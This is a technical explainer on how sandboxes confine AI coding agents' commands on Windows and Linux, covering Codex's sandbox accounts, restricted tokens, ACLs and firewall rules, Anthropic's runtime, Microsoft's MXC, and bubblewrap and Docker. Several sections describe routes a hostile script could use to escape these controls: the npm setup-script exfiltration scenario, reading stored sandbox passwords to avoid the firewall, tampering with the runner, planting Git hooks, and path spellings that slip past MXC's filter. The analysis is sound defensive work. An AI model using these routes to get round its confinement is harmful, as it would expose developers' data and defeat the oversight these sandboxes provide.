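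For programs that get error 1314, Microsoft recommends CreateProcessWithLogonW, which needs no special privilege, although the account must have permission to sign in interactively. The function takes a user name and password, and Microsoft's *CreateProcessWithLogonW function (winbase.h)* says the caller doesn't have to obtain a token first. But the caller can't supply a restricted token, so the new process always has the account's ordinary one.

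OpenAI therefore uses CreateProcessWithLogonW to start the runner, and the runner starts the command:

1. codex.exe calls CreateProcessWithLogonW with the sandbox account's name and password. Windows signs the account in and starts codex-command-runner.exe.
2. codex.exe sends the runner the command through a named pipe, which is a channel between two processes.
3. The runner calls OpenProcessToken on itself to get its own token.
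4. It calls GetTokenInformation to find the SID of its login session, which has to go on the second list.
5. It calls CreateRestrictedToken to make a write-restricted copy of its token, with the second list attached.
6. It calls CreateProcessAsUserW with the copy, and Windows starts the command.

CreateProcessAsUserW failed in codex.exe. It succeeds in the runner because the runner is already under the sandbox account, so the token it passes is a restricted copy of its own.

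The runner stays alive while the command runs and sends the command's output and exit code back to codex.exe. Until March 2026, codex.exe put each request in a file, which the runner deleted after reading. OpenAI replaced the file with the named pipe because it wanted Codex to control long-running sessions, in which the harness has to send input and receive output while the command is running. On macOS and Linux, the harness can generally start and control the sandboxed process directly, so it doesn't need a runner.

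The runner also handles some of the cleanup. In the *Windows Sandbox* code that OpenAI was using in early March, the runner turned off Windows' error dialogs for crashing programs, which nobody could have closed on an invisible desktop. It also put the command in a job object that ends all its processes when the runner closes it.

However, that version started the command before adding it to the job, so a child process created in between could escape the job. MXC closes this gap by creating the process suspended. An escaped child process would still have had the restricted token, so it could have kept running but wouldn't have gained any access.

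### A fourth SID for the Ninja build tool

The second list can also break communication between a command's own processes. In December 2025, OpenAI had to change the default ACL that Windows gives new objects because commands that piped one program's output into another were failing.

A related fault affected Ninja, a tool that runs the steps of a software build. Ninja creates named pipes to detect when each step has finished, and Windows gives these pipes a default ACL that grants access to their owner, the sandbox account. The second list didn't include that account, so part of the communication failed. Each step finished successfully, but Ninja never detected this and waited forever. OpenAI fixed the fault on 30 April 2026 by adding the account's own SID to the second list (iceweasel-oai, 2026, *Fix elevated Windows sandbox named-pipe access*). Wiesen's description, published two weeks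 later, still gives only the original three entries.

OpenAI couldn't safely make the same change in the unelevated sandbox. The account's SID there is the developer's, so almost any write the developer could make would have passed both checks. Ninja still hangs in that version. The separate account therefore allows a compatibility fix as well as stronger limits.

The fix lets commands do slightly more. According to iceweasel-oai, OpenAI doesn't grant file access to the accounts by name, so the extra SID gives commands access to few additional files. A reviewer at OpenAI pointed out that a command could now write to files the account owns in its own profile, and accepted this because the account isn't the developer's.

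The runner may be a more important case. Its process also belongs to the sandbox account, so a command might be able to tamper with it unless the runner tightens its own ACL. An attacker who took over the runner would have the sandbox account's ordinary token and could change the project in C:\src. They would still not be running as the developer, and the firewall would still block CodexSandboxOffline.

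### Where Codex keeps the passwords

Because codex.exe needs a password for each launch, Codex has to store the passwords of both accounts. The setup program encrypts them with DPAPI, and OpenAI originally used its default setting, which ties the data to one user.

This caused a bug when the developer wasn't an administrator. Someone else approved the setup with an administrator account, so Windows encrypted the passwords for that account. When codex.exe later ran as the developer, it couldn't decrypt them. In January 2026, OpenAI switched to machine scope, which ties the data to the computer instead.

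With machine scope, any user on the computer can decrypt the data, according to Microsoft's *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)*, so the sandbox accounts can too. Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* explains that DPAPI only encrypts data and leaves the application to store the result, so keeping the passwords from those accounts depends on the file's ACL. In the same change, OpenAI moved the passwords to .codex\.sandbox-secrets, a folder that the sandbox accounts can't read.

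Encryption still helps if the file leaves the machine, for example in a stolen backup, because another computer normally can't decrypt it. Even so, OpenAI tells users not to send the folder's contents when reporting a problem.

The ACL matters because a command running under CodexSandboxOffline that could read the password file could try to sign in as CodexSandboxOnline and avoid the firewall rule. It could also try to bypass the runner and start a process without a restricted token. The folder is normally inside the developer's profile, and the setup program lets the sandbox accounts read much of that profile, so a mistake in those permissions could expose the folder.

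Switching to the unelevated sandbox creates another risk, because an agent there can probably read the passwords of the two sandbox accounts if those accounts still exist. Its commands run under the developer's account, which must be able to read the passwords so that codex.exe can use them.

A permanent Windows service running as LocalSystem could avoid this by holding the passwords itself and starting restricted processes without a runner. But a flaw in such a service could give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a flaw in the runner gives access only to a sandbox account.

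### Anthropic's runtime and OpenAI's MXC option

Anthropic has built a similar combination for its sandbox runtime, an open-source package that can confine Claude Code or another program. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, which examines version 0.0.65, lists five parts in the Windows backend:

- a dedicated local account
- a block on outgoing traffic, built on the Windows Filtering Platform, which Windows Firewall also uses
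- ACL entries on files
- a restricted token
- a job object

The network filters match the account's SID, just as OpenAI's firewall rule does.

The runtime is meant to restrict network access more selectively than Codex's accounts do. On macOS and Linux, its proxies allow connections only to listed domains. If the Windows filters block all traffic that bypasses those proxies, a package manager could still reach a listed package registry, but a hostile script couldn't reach an attacker's unlisted server.

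Grida found, though, that the runtime shares one network policy across the whole process that manages it, so two simultaneous commands can't have different lists of domains. Codex can run one command offline and another online at the same time, because each command's account determines its network access.

The Windows backend is still in alpha. Grida advises developers not to treat it as equivalent to the macOS and Linux versions, and to turn off features that need a sandbox until they have packaged and tested the backend themselves. Anthropic calls the whole runtime a beta research preview, and its instructions for using the runtime with Claude Code cover macOS, Linux and the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

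Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't support native Windows either. Anthropic directs Windows users to version 2 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a container or a virtual machine. It runs Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a full virtual machine on Windows (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has written a Windows sandbox much like OpenAI's but hasn't yet built it into Claude Code.

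Where Claude Code's built-in sandbox works, it confines shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools, which run directly on the host. Developers can confine those tools too by running all of Claude Code inside the runtime.

In September 2026, OpenAI added MXC to Codex as an alternative to its own sandboxes for confining commands, according to commit messages collected in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026). The setting that makes Codex prefer MXC is off by default, but the messages already refer to the elevated and unelevated sandboxes as "legacy". MXC can't stop a command from connecting to servers on the developer's own machine when Codex manages the command's network access through it.

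### One package install under both accounts

Suppose the developer asks Codex to add a charting library to a JavaScript project. The model chooses `npm install`, which downloads the library and runs its setup script. An attacker has added code to the script that looks for private files and sends them to a server.

Codex first runs the command under CodexSandboxOffline. npm starts, but the firewall blocks its connection to the package registry, so the installation fails before any of the library's code has run. If the developer then approves network access, Codex runs the command again under CodexSandboxOnline. Vaughan (2026) gives this kind of installation as a typical use of the online account.

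This time npm downloads the library and starts the setup script, which inherits the restricted token. The table shows what decides each request and, for comparison, the result under the offline account, where the script could run if the library were already on the disk.

| Request | What decides it | Offline account | Online account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load npm from Program Files | Ordinary SIDs: Users may read | Allowed | Allowed |
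| Connect to the package registry | Firewall rule for the account's SID | Refused | Allowed |
| Unpack the library in the workspace | Ordinary SIDs: SandboxUsers may write. Second list: the workspace's synthetic SID may write | Allowed | Allowed |
| Plant a script in the workspace's .git folder | Second list: an entry denies writing to the workspace's synthetic SID | Refused | Refused |
| Change another project in C:\src | Ordinary SIDs: Authenticated Users may write. Second list: no entry allows it | Refused | Refused |
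| Read the developer's login key | Ordinary SIDs: no entry allows it | Refused | Refused |
| Read a tax return in a folder opened during setup | Ordinary SIDs: SandboxUsers may read | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the sandbox accounts' passwords | Ordinary SIDs: no access for the sandbox accounts | Refused | Refused |
| Send the tax return to the attacker's server | Firewall rule for the account's SID | Refused | Allowed |

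The script can also write to the temporary folder under either account, an exception that *Windows Sandbox Security Details*, an early OpenAI document, lists.

The login key is protected partly by luck. The setup program used to give the sandbox accounts read access to .ssh, the folder that holds such keys. OpenAI stopped this in February 2026, after users found that the remote-login program OpenSSH displays a warning when other accounts can read its keys.

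The file checks give the same results under both accounts, but the attack succeeds only under the online one. When the developer lets npm reach the registry, the setup script can also reach any server, because npm and the script share an account and a token. The developer probably meant to approve a download, but Windows can't distinguish it from the upload that follows.

A cautious developer can have Codex download a library under the online account without running its setup script, using npm's `--ignore-scripts` option. Codex can then run the script under the offline account with `npm rebuild`. This works for many packages, but it fails if the script has to download more files.

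Even then, the library stays in the workspace, and both accounts can read it. During the offline step, the script could copy the tax return into the project folder. If the developer later approves network access for a test that loads the library, the library's code will run under CodexSandboxOnline and can send the copy over the network.

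## Setting up the sandbox and removing it

To set up its unelevated sandbox, Codex only has to generate a synthetic SID and add entries for it to a few ACLs before running its first command. The elevated sandbox also needs two accounts, a firewall rule and permission to read much of the disk. All of these stay on the machine after Codex exits, so somebody eventually has to remove them.

### What setup creates

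This table combines the steps that Wiesen describes with additions from OpenAI's change log, *Commit graph*.

| What setup creates | Purpose | Does this need an administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic SIDs, which Codex saves in a file in the developer's .codex folder | Name the sandbox in ACLs | No |
| The accounts CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline | Run the agent's commands | Yes |
| A group that contains both accounts | Lets one ACL entry cover both | Yes |
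| The right to sign in, if the accounts lack it | Lets Windows start a process under them | Yes |
| An encrypted file with the accounts' passwords | Lets codex.exe sign the accounts in | No, but setting the passwords does |
| A firewall rule for CodexSandboxOffline | Blocks outbound connections | Yes |
| Write entries on the workspace | Let commands change the project | Not if the developer owns the folder |
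| Read entries on the developer's files and common program folders | Let tools find what they need | Only outside the developer's own folders |
| A copy of the command runner | Gives the accounts a copy they can run | No |
| Registry settings and folder flags that hide the accounts | Keep the accounts out of the developer's way | Yes, for the registry settings |

An administrator approves setup once. Codex later runs the same setup program without administrator rights to update folder permissions before a command starts. This step is called setup refresh.

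During the first setup, the developer waits while the program adds the workspace's entries. A background process then grants read access, which is a much larger job. This split caused several problems in December 2025. One was that the sandbox accounts couldn't run the command runner until the background process reached its folder, so OpenAI moved that folder to the front of the queue.

PowerShell, a Windows command shell, had a related problem. It can't use the workspace as its current folder unless it can access every folder on the path, and the accounts couldn't yet read the folders above the workspace. As a workaround, OpenAI's setup creates a junction, a folder entry that redirects to another folder, in the sandbox account's profile and points it at the workspace. Codex uses the junction until the background process finishes. The junction doesn't grant any access, because Windows still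 checks the workspace's ACL.

A completed setup can also go out of date. In January 2026, OpenAI noticed that ACLs on some machines had drifted, so it raised the setup version number to make Codex run setup again.

### Why setup fails

Setup fails most simply when someone declines the administrator prompt, but company policy is harder to deal with. OpenAI warns that some managed machines block new local accounts and groups, firewall changes, or the sign-in rights that the sandbox accounts need. Companies that manage accounts centrally have reason to forbid local ones, which are harder to monitor and disable. Codex can't override such a policy, so it falls back to the unelevated sandbox unless the IT department makes an exception.

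Sometimes setup creates the accounts, but every command fails with Windows error 1385, which means Windows has refused the type of sign-in the command needs. Windows grants sign-in rights separately from accounts, with different rights for signing in at the keyboard, over a network and as a service. Codex needs the keyboard type to start its command runner. If a company grants that type only to its employee groups, Windows will refuse CodexSandboxOffline even with the correct password. Many companies regularly reapply these rules from a central server, which may undo a fix made on one laptop.

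Elevated setup originally looked up Windows' built-in groups by their English names, so it failed on installations in other languages, such as German, where the Users group is called Benutzer. That group's SID is S-1-5-32-545 in every language, and in January 2026 OpenAI changed setup to use SIDs. A removal script also needs to look up groups by SID.

Other failures involve Codex's helper programs. The sandbox accounts couldn't reliably run the command runner from WindowsApps, the protected folder where Windows installs Microsoft Store apps, so they need their own copy. If the copying fails, Codex falls back to running it from the original location.

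The setup program has had similar trouble even under the developer's own account. *Codex Desktop for Windows*, an August 2026 forum post that Codex wrote from a user's diagnostic session, describes a setup refresh that failed with error 5, "access denied", because Windows wouldn't start the setup program from WindowsApps. Windows did start an identical copy in the user's profile, which rules out a damaged file. The exact cause remained unknown, but the user got Codex working by setting an environment variable that made it run from the profile. The failure stopped all sandboxed work but didn't cause Codex to run any commands outside the sandbox.

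An earlier fault produced error 740, which means that a program needs administrator approval. Windows treats some programs as installers, partly because their names contain words such as "setup", and requires approval to run them unless the program's manifest, an embedded description, specifies the rights it needs. According to *Codex Desktop for Windows*, OpenAI changed how it built its sandbox programs on 20 May 2026, and a user reported the error two days later. OpenAI restored the setup program's manifest on 3 June. One user who reported error 740 on OpenAI's forum had no working sandbox, because the unelevated sandbox failed as well.

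Reinstalling Codex doesn't always help. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, a user describes completely uninstalling and reinstalling Codex, after which even a command that only displays the current folder still failed during setup refresh.

Since September 2026, developers have been able to avoid these setup steps by selecting MXC as Codex's sandbox. According to commit messages that Navigara collected, Codex then treats the sandbox as ready and skips the older setup prompts. If a developer explicitly selects MXC and it isn't available, Codex returns an error instead of switching to another sandbox.

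### Giving a new account access to the developer's files

The project, Git's settings and personal tools are often in the developer's profile, which a new account can't open, so many ordinary commands would fail without extra permissions. OpenAI wants sandboxed commands to be able to read whatever the developer can. Setup checks the developer's profile, the Windows folder, both Program Files folders and ProgramData, and adds permission entries that let the sandbox accounts read any of these folders they can't already read.

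These entries undo much of the privacy the separate account provided. The agent can again read tax returns, photographs and other clients' source code in the profile. It still can't change those files, open the developer's running programs or decrypt passwords that Windows has encrypted for the developer's account.

Passwords and keys stored in plain text don't have that protection. The firewall rule stops CodexSandboxOffline from sending them out, but CodexSandboxOnline can send them anywhere. So a company that chooses the elevated sandbox mainly to keep an agent away from private documents will get less protection than it may expect from a separate account.

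The agent still can't read some folders, for instance because their ACLs block inheritance from the folders above. The developer can open such a folder with the command `/sandbox-add-read-dir`, which OpenAI says lets the agent read it for the rest of the session. But ACL entries don't expire by themselves, so a developer who opens a sensitive folder should check its permissions afterwards.

### How the read entries broke SSH

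Developers use SSH to sign in to remote machines and upload code, and they usually keep the private key that proves their identity in the .ssh folder of their profile. OpenSSH refuses a private key that other accounts can read, because somebody may already have copied it. Codex's read entries spread from the profile to .ssh, so OpenSSH stopped accepting the keys.

As a result, a developer who ran `git push` in an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox could fail to sign in to the server, even though no agent was running and the key hadn't changed.

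Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* summarises a GitHub discussion that began in February 2026. Besides the SSH failures, one user blamed the new entries for copy-protection errors in the Vivaldi browser and access errors in Cricut Design Space, a craft program. Reinstalling those programs didn't help, but removing the entries by hand did. Some users found that Codex had also added its accounts to the permissions of entire secondary drives.

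OpenAI initially replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that users who objected could switch to the unelevated sandbox. Switching avoids the SSH problem because commands that run under the developer's account don't need extra read entries. But it doesn't help with privacy, because the agent can then read the SSH keys directly.

On 26 February, OpenAI changed setup so that it no longer adds read entries to .ssh and nine other folders (*don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*). Setup now goes through the top level of the profile and adds a read entry to every file and folder except those ten. The excluded folders include .aws, .azure and .kube, where cloud tools often keep login details.

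The February change left several gaps. It matches complete names, so it excludes the .npm folder but not .npmrc, where npm can store a login token in plain text. If setup couldn't list the profile's contents, it granted access to the whole profile, including .ssh. The change also didn't remove existing entries, so developers whose keys had already stopped working may have had to fix the permissions themselves.

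*windows-sandbox-rs* describes two more changes that OpenAI made in April. Codex stopped adding entries to the profile folder itself, which should also close the gap that appeared when setup couldn't list the profile. It also began checking the developer's SSH settings for keys stored elsewhere. If the settings mention a key in C:\Users\me\.keys, setup doesn't add entries to the .keys folder. The check excludes whole top-level folders, so keeping a key anywhere inside Documents would apparently stop setup from adding entries to Documents at all.

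### Sharing top-level folders in MXC

MXC's session containers have a similar problem, because sharing a folder with the agent's account also shares everything below it. If a harness shares C:\ so that the agent can read one settings file, the agent may get access to most of the drive.

In a code comment that Holmwood quotes, Microsoft's developers call this "catastrophic" for drive roots and system folders. They added an emergency filter that silently discards requests to share any of the 26 possible drive roots, the Windows folder, C:\Users, Program Files or ProgramData. A developer may find out that a request was discarded only when a command can't open a file.

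The filter compares the text of each path, so it misses some alternative spellings, such as the short name PROGRA~1 for Program Files. It also doesn't detect a junction that leads to a blocked folder. A harness is unlikely to use either by accident.

The developer's own profile is probably a bigger risk. The filter blocks C:\Users but not C:\Users\me, so a harness can still share the whole profile, including .ssh. It may not be able to exclude .ssh, because Microsoft's preview notes listed denied paths as not yet supported on Windows. OpenSSH would probably reject the keys in this case too. Microsoft's developers think the proper fix belongs in Windows. Until they make it, it's safer for a harness to share only the project and the specific tool folders it needs.

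### The cost of one entry on 200,000 files

Windows stores inherited ACL entries in each file's own ACL, so it doesn't have to search the parent folders each time a program asks for access. New files get their inherited entries when a program creates them. If a harness adds an inheritable entry to a folder that already contains files, Windows has to update every ACL in the folder.

Suppose a JavaScript project contains 200,000 files and folders, mostly installed packages. If Windows updates r of them per second and setup makes p passes over the project, then

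time in seconds = 200,000 × p ÷ r

The rates below are assumptions for illustration only. Wiesen doesn't give a figure, but says the time needed depends on how the workspace's folders are arranged. Disk speed and antivirus software probably also matter.

| Assumed rate | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per second | 200 seconds | 400 seconds |
| 5,000 per second | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
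| 20,000 per second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

Setup takes two passes if it adds an entry for each sandbox account separately, but only one if it adds both entries together or adds a single entry for a group that contains both accounts. OpenAI began adding the two accounts' read entries together in December 2025 and switched to a group the next month, partly so that it could add more accounts later. Removing an entry takes another pass.

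Disk space matters much less. An entry for a SID of this length takes 36 bytes, so 200,000 separate copies would need 7.2 megabytes. The actual figure is lower because NTFS, the usual Windows disk format, stores identical ACLs only once.

Two passes running at the same time can also interfere with each other. To add an entry, a program reads the ACL, adds the entry and writes the whole list back. If two programs read the same list before either writes, the later write erases the other's entry. To prevent this, OpenAI stopped setup from creating read and write entries on the same folder. It also allows only one background helper to run at a time.

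Codex's file rules are harder to change on Windows than on macOS because Codex may have to update the whole workspace again. On macOS, it can generate a different policy file.

### A safe order for removal

If a developer stops using Codex on one project, only the entries for that project's synthetic SID need to go, because other projects still use the accounts and firewall rule. Removing the whole sandbox takes more care, since some steps destroy information that others need. The following order avoids this:

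1. **Close Codex and end every process that it started.** This includes the background helper, which could otherwise add new entries while the developer is removing old ones. A running command can also keep the account's profile in use.
2. **Unload and delete the sandbox accounts' profiles.** Windows can't delete a profile while the account's registry hive is loaded, and restarting the computer usually unloads it. Windows' own profile tool is safer than deleting the folder by hand, because it also deletes the profile's registry record. Before using any script, remove junctions that point to the workspace, since a script that follows one could delete the real project.
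3. **Remove the ACL entries while the accounts still exist.** Windows can then show the accounts' names. Once the accounts are gone, it shows only their SIDs, which are hard to distinguish from those of other deleted users. Synthetic SIDs never had names, so Codex's file of SIDs has to stay until this step is complete. Remove both allowing and denying entries, but don't restore an old copy of the whole ACL, because that would erase any permissions someone has added since.
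4. **Disable both accounts, then delete the firewall rule.** Disabling them first prevents a new process from running under CodexSandboxOffline without the network block. The rule identifies the account by SID, so it's also easier to recognise while the account exists.
5. **Delete the stored passwords.** If an error or company policy then prevents the developer from deleting the accounts, another program can't use the saved passwords to sign in.
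6. **Delete the accounts and their group.** The group may have the name CodexSandboxUsers. Any sign-in rights and registry settings that setup added for the accounts should go too.

MXC removes its session containers in a similar order, stopping the agent's session before removing its user. It leaves the harness's registration with Windows in place because other sandboxes the developer is running may share it.

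### What users have found left behind

Most of the evidence about leftovers comes from users' bug reports, which describe what someone found on a particular machine but rarely establish the cause.

In May 2026, a Codex user reported about 170 leftover temporary profile folders on a Windows 11 machine, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Details Codex Windows Sandbox Redesign With Two Local Accounts, DPAPI Credentials* (2026), an AI-written article. Windows can create a temporary profile when it fails to load an account's normal one. The user suggested that repeated failed sign-ins or a fault in unloading profiles might be the cause, but hadn't confirmed either. The report was still open in mid-May.

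Other Codex users reported that login sessions for CodexSandboxOffline stayed in memory after commands had ended, according to *Codex Sandbox Making Windows Slow?*, a blog post by the company Aident AI. Codex signs the account in for each launch, so a long task with many commands could leave many sessions behind and gradually slow the computer. Aident AI recommends updating Codex and restarting Windows, and warns against ending lsass.exe, the Windows process that manages sign-ins.

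Uninstalling Codex can also leave ACL entries behind. Gadget Hacks reports that users afterward found entries for its accounts throughout their disks.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described a similar problem in *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*. On a Windows 11 Home machine, the user found ACLs containing orphaned SIDs, which no longer belonged to any account or sandbox. The user reported that these repeatedly stopped Antigravity's agent from running commands and prevented other programs, including Discord, from starting. Removing the SIDs by hand fixed the problem until it happened again.

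The orphaned entries probably aren't the whole explanation. Windows skips an ACL entry if its SID isn't in the process's token, so an entry for a deleted account can't block Discord by itself. Antigravity may also have removed a permission that Discord needed, or Discord may have rejected an unfamiliar ACL, as OpenSSH does. The same reasoning applies to the Vivaldi and Cricut errors.

There is less evidence that Codex leaves its accounts behind. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, the user found both accounts and their group after uninstalling and reinstalling Codex. They may have survived the uninstall, or the new installation may have recreated them. Setup tries to hide the accounts from the sign-in screen, so a developer who has uninstalled Codex should check for them with `net user`.

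A leftover account is a greater security risk than an ACL entry for a deleted one. The old entry can't give a new account access, because the new account has a different SID. But an account that still exists keeps all its permissions, and another program may be able to sign in with it if the saved passwords remain.

Leftover entries for an AppContainer can become active again because Windows always derives the same package SID from a given sandbox name. If a harness later creates a sandbox with an old name, that sandbox gets whatever access those entries still allow. Codex's synthetic SIDs carry a similar risk if a new installation reuses the old file of SIDs.

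### How MXC recovers from a crash

When MXC's process container uses ACL entries on the developer's files, it saves a record of each one. Holmwood found that the container normally reverses them when the sandbox ends. It also tries to reverse them if the program fails internally or the developer presses Ctrl-C.

These measures can't help if the power fails. If a laptop's battery runs out after MXC gives a sandbox access to a project, the entry that grants this access is still on the disk when Windows restarts, but so is MXC's record of it. The next time MXC starts, it reads the record and removes the entry.

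Until then, the entry stays active, and it may stay permanently if the developer uninstalls MXC without starting it again. It is safer for a program to save its record of an entry before adding the entry. If the program adds the entry first and crashes before saving the record, it won't remove the entry later because it has no record of it. If it saves the record first, the worst result of a crash between the two steps is a record of an entry that doesn't exist.

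MXC's optional file broker, which standard builds left out in June 2026, avoids this problem because it doesn't change the files' ACLs. MXC can clear a sandbox's list of permitted folders with one command. The list may survive a crash, but it's in one place, so MXC doesn't have to search the disk for individual entries. The broker also avoids having to update 200,000 ACLs, since permission for a folder covers everything inside it.

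With session containers, a harness that keeps a session open must stop it and remove the agent's user. If the harness crashes first, the user and its access to shared folders may remain, so the harness should save the session's identifier and check for unfinished sessions when it next starts.

Codex also checks its ACL entries before running commands, but mainly to add missing ones. Its accounts and folder permissions are meant to persist between sessions, so this check doesn't replace an uninstaller.

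## How containers isolate an agent

Restricted tokens and separate accounts leave the developer's files in place, and Windows denies some of the agent's requests for them. A container gives the agent a different view of the machine, without most of those files. If a script running under CodexSandboxOffline tries to open the developer's login key, Windows finds the file, checks its ACL and denies access. If the script runs in a container that doesn't include the key's folder, the kernel returns a "no such file" error.

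On Windows, a shared folder that the Everyone group can write to stays open to the agent until somebody notices it. In a container, an overlooked folder is absent, whatever its permissions. Overlooked tools and settings files are absent too, so commands that need them fail.

Most containers for coding agents run Linux. On Windows, Docker normally runs them inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the Windows kernel.

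### Namespaces and the missing files

Linux creates the separate view with namespaces. Each namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one kind of system resource, such as the list of running processes.

| Namespace | What it hides from the process |
|---|---|
| Mount | Files and folders that nobody has attached to its view |
| Process ID | Processes outside the container |
| Network | The host's network connections and local services |
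| IPC | Shared memory and similar channels between outside programs |
| User | The host's user and group numbers, apart from those mapped into the container |
| UTS | The host's computer name |

The mount namespace controls which files are present. Mounting a folder means attaching it at a particular path. Suppose the harness starts with an empty top folder and mounts only the system's programs and the project, /home/me/shop. If a script then tries to open /home/me/photos/cat.jpg, the kernel follows the path one folder at a time and stops at "photos", which isn't there, so it never checks the photograph's permissions.

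Mounting a folder is a single operation, even if the folder contains 200,000 files, so the harness doesn't have to update each file's ACL. It can also make the mount read-only without changing the files' own permissions. The mount disappears when the last process in the namespace exits, so there are no permission entries to remove.

A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which programs inside it can reach each other. An agent in the container can't reach a test database on the host that accepts local connections without a password, because the agent's local connections stay inside the container. A separate account wouldn't block those connections. Tests run in the container will fail if they need the database.

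If the agent needs access to certain websites, the harness can give it a route to a proxy that checks each requested site. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends mounting a Unix socket, a communication channel that appears as a file, in a container that otherwise has no network. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can only check the site name that the program supplies, and hostile code can sometimes use an allowed name to reach a different site.

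### Capabilities, system-call filters and resource limits

Namespaces hide resources, but the process can still send requests to the kernel. Containers therefore add other restrictions.

Linux divides the powers of root, its administrator account, into capabilities, which resemble Windows privileges. For example, NET_ADMIN allows a process to change network settings. If the harness drops every capability, even a process running as root has few of root's usual powers. The no-new-privileges setting stops the process from regaining power by starting a program that normally runs with the program owner's rights.

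A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, and a seccomp filter blocks chosen calls. Linux has more than 300 system calls, according to *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Docker's default filter blocks about 44, and a custom filter can block more. The filter can check which call a program is making, but not the text of a file path, so it can't allow access to the project while blocking access to the photographs. It is meant to keep hostile code away from kernel functions that the agent doesn't need, much as MXC can block win32k.sys on Windows.

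Control groups limit the resources a container can use. Anthropic's sample Docker command allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes, so a runaway test can't use up everything the machine has. Job objects set these limits on Windows.

### User accounts inside a container

Linux identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0. Many containers run their programs as root unless somebody chooses another user. Anthropic's sample sets the user to 1000, which uses a low-privilege account inside the container.

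But 1000 is also the usual user ID of the first personal account on a Linux machine. Without a user namespace, the kernel treats the two as the same account. The developer therefore owns the files the agent creates, which is convenient, but code that escapes the container may also have the developer's rights.

A user namespace can translate the numbers. Docker's `userns-remap` option does this by adding a base value:

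user number on the host = base + user number in the container

With a base of 100,000, the container's root becomes host user 100,000 and its user 1000 becomes host user 101,000. Neither ID belongs to a real person, so a process that escapes has few rights on the host. As on Windows, the drawback is that user 101,000 can't write to the developer's project until somebody gives it permission.

A sandboxed process can show a different user ID without running under a separate account. In an ArchWiki example, a developer starts a sandboxed shell as user 256, and the host's program files appear inside it to belong to "nobody". However, an ordinary Linux user can normally map only their own account into a namespace, so the kernel still uses the developer's rights when the shell opens a file. The developer's files are therefore safe only if they are missing from the sandbox or read-only there.

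### Bubblewrap and the host's own files

A Docker container starts from an image, a package of files that usually contains a small Linux system and the tools for a job. Bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code use on Linux, starts with an empty root folder instead of an image and mounts the host folders its caller lists. Anthropic chose it so developers could limit Claude Code without starting and managing a full container.

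OpenAI switched Codex from Landlock to bubblewrap in version 0.115, and Codex combines bubblewrap with a seccomp filter. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts file access without changing a process's view of the file system. It is now only a fallback in Codex, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. According to the same study, Google's Gemini CLI can use Docker, bubblewrap or gVisor on Linux and restricted tokens on Windows, while the open-source agent OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox.

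According to Bubblewrap's documentation, the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes. By default, Codex mounts the whole disk read-only, mounts the workspace again as writable, and then makes folders such as .git read-only. Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read almost everything by default, including the .ssh folder, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. For files, these defaults give much the same result as a write-restricted token on Windows.

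The defaults are easier to tighten on Linux, though. With two lines of settings, a Claude Code user can hide the home folder and make only the project visible, without changing any file permissions.

Like Codex's Windows sandbox, Bubblewrap has trouble protecting folders that don't exist yet. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list of protected paths when it starts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later, so the agent could plant a Git hook in it. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it protects new repositories too.

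Bubblewrap must also create a user namespace when an ordinary user runs it, as Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* notes. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because these let ordinary users reach kernel code otherwise open only to root. Ubuntu 24.04, for example, blocks bubblewrap's namespaces until an administrator adds an exception. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company that depends on the sandbox should turn on the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes Claude Code stop instead.

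### One project in bubblewrap and in Docker

Suppose the project in /home/me/shop uses Python, and its Python packages are in a folder called .venv inside the project. The developer wants the agent to run the tests offline without seeing the rest of the home folder. On a typical Linux machine, a bubblewrap command for this might look as follows:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
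  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /home/me/shop /home/me/shop \
  --ro-bind /home/me/shop/.git /home/me/shop/.git \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
  --new-session --chdir /home/me/shop \
  .venv/bin/python -m pytest
```

The first line after `bwrap` mounts the host's installed programs read-only, and the three links recreate paths that Linux programs use. The `--bind` line makes the project writable, and the line after it protects .git. The `--unshare` options create the other namespaces.

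To use Docker, the developer builds an image with Python, Git and the necessary libraries, then starts a container from it with the project mounted at a path such as /workspace.

| What the agent needs | Bubblewrap | Docker image |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Git and system libraries | Mount the host's copies | Install them in the image |
| The project | Mount it as writable | Mount it as writable |
| Packages in .venv | Usually work unchanged | Usually need reinstalling |
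| The developer's Git settings | Mount the file | Copy or mount the file |
| Downloaded package cache | Mount it or start without one | Mount it or start without one |
| The developer's login key | Leave it out | Leave it out |

The packages in .venv need reinstalling because the folder records the location of the Python that the developer used to create it. In the image, Python may be in a different place or a different version, and packages with compiled parts may not be compatible with the image's libraries.

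With bubblewrap, an update to the host's Python is available to the agent immediately. A Docker image stays the same until somebody rebuilds it, which gives every member of a team the same tools but can preserve old security flaws. An image is therefore more useful for a shared, repeatable environment, while bubblewrap is more convenient for an agent that should use the tools already installed on the developer's machine.

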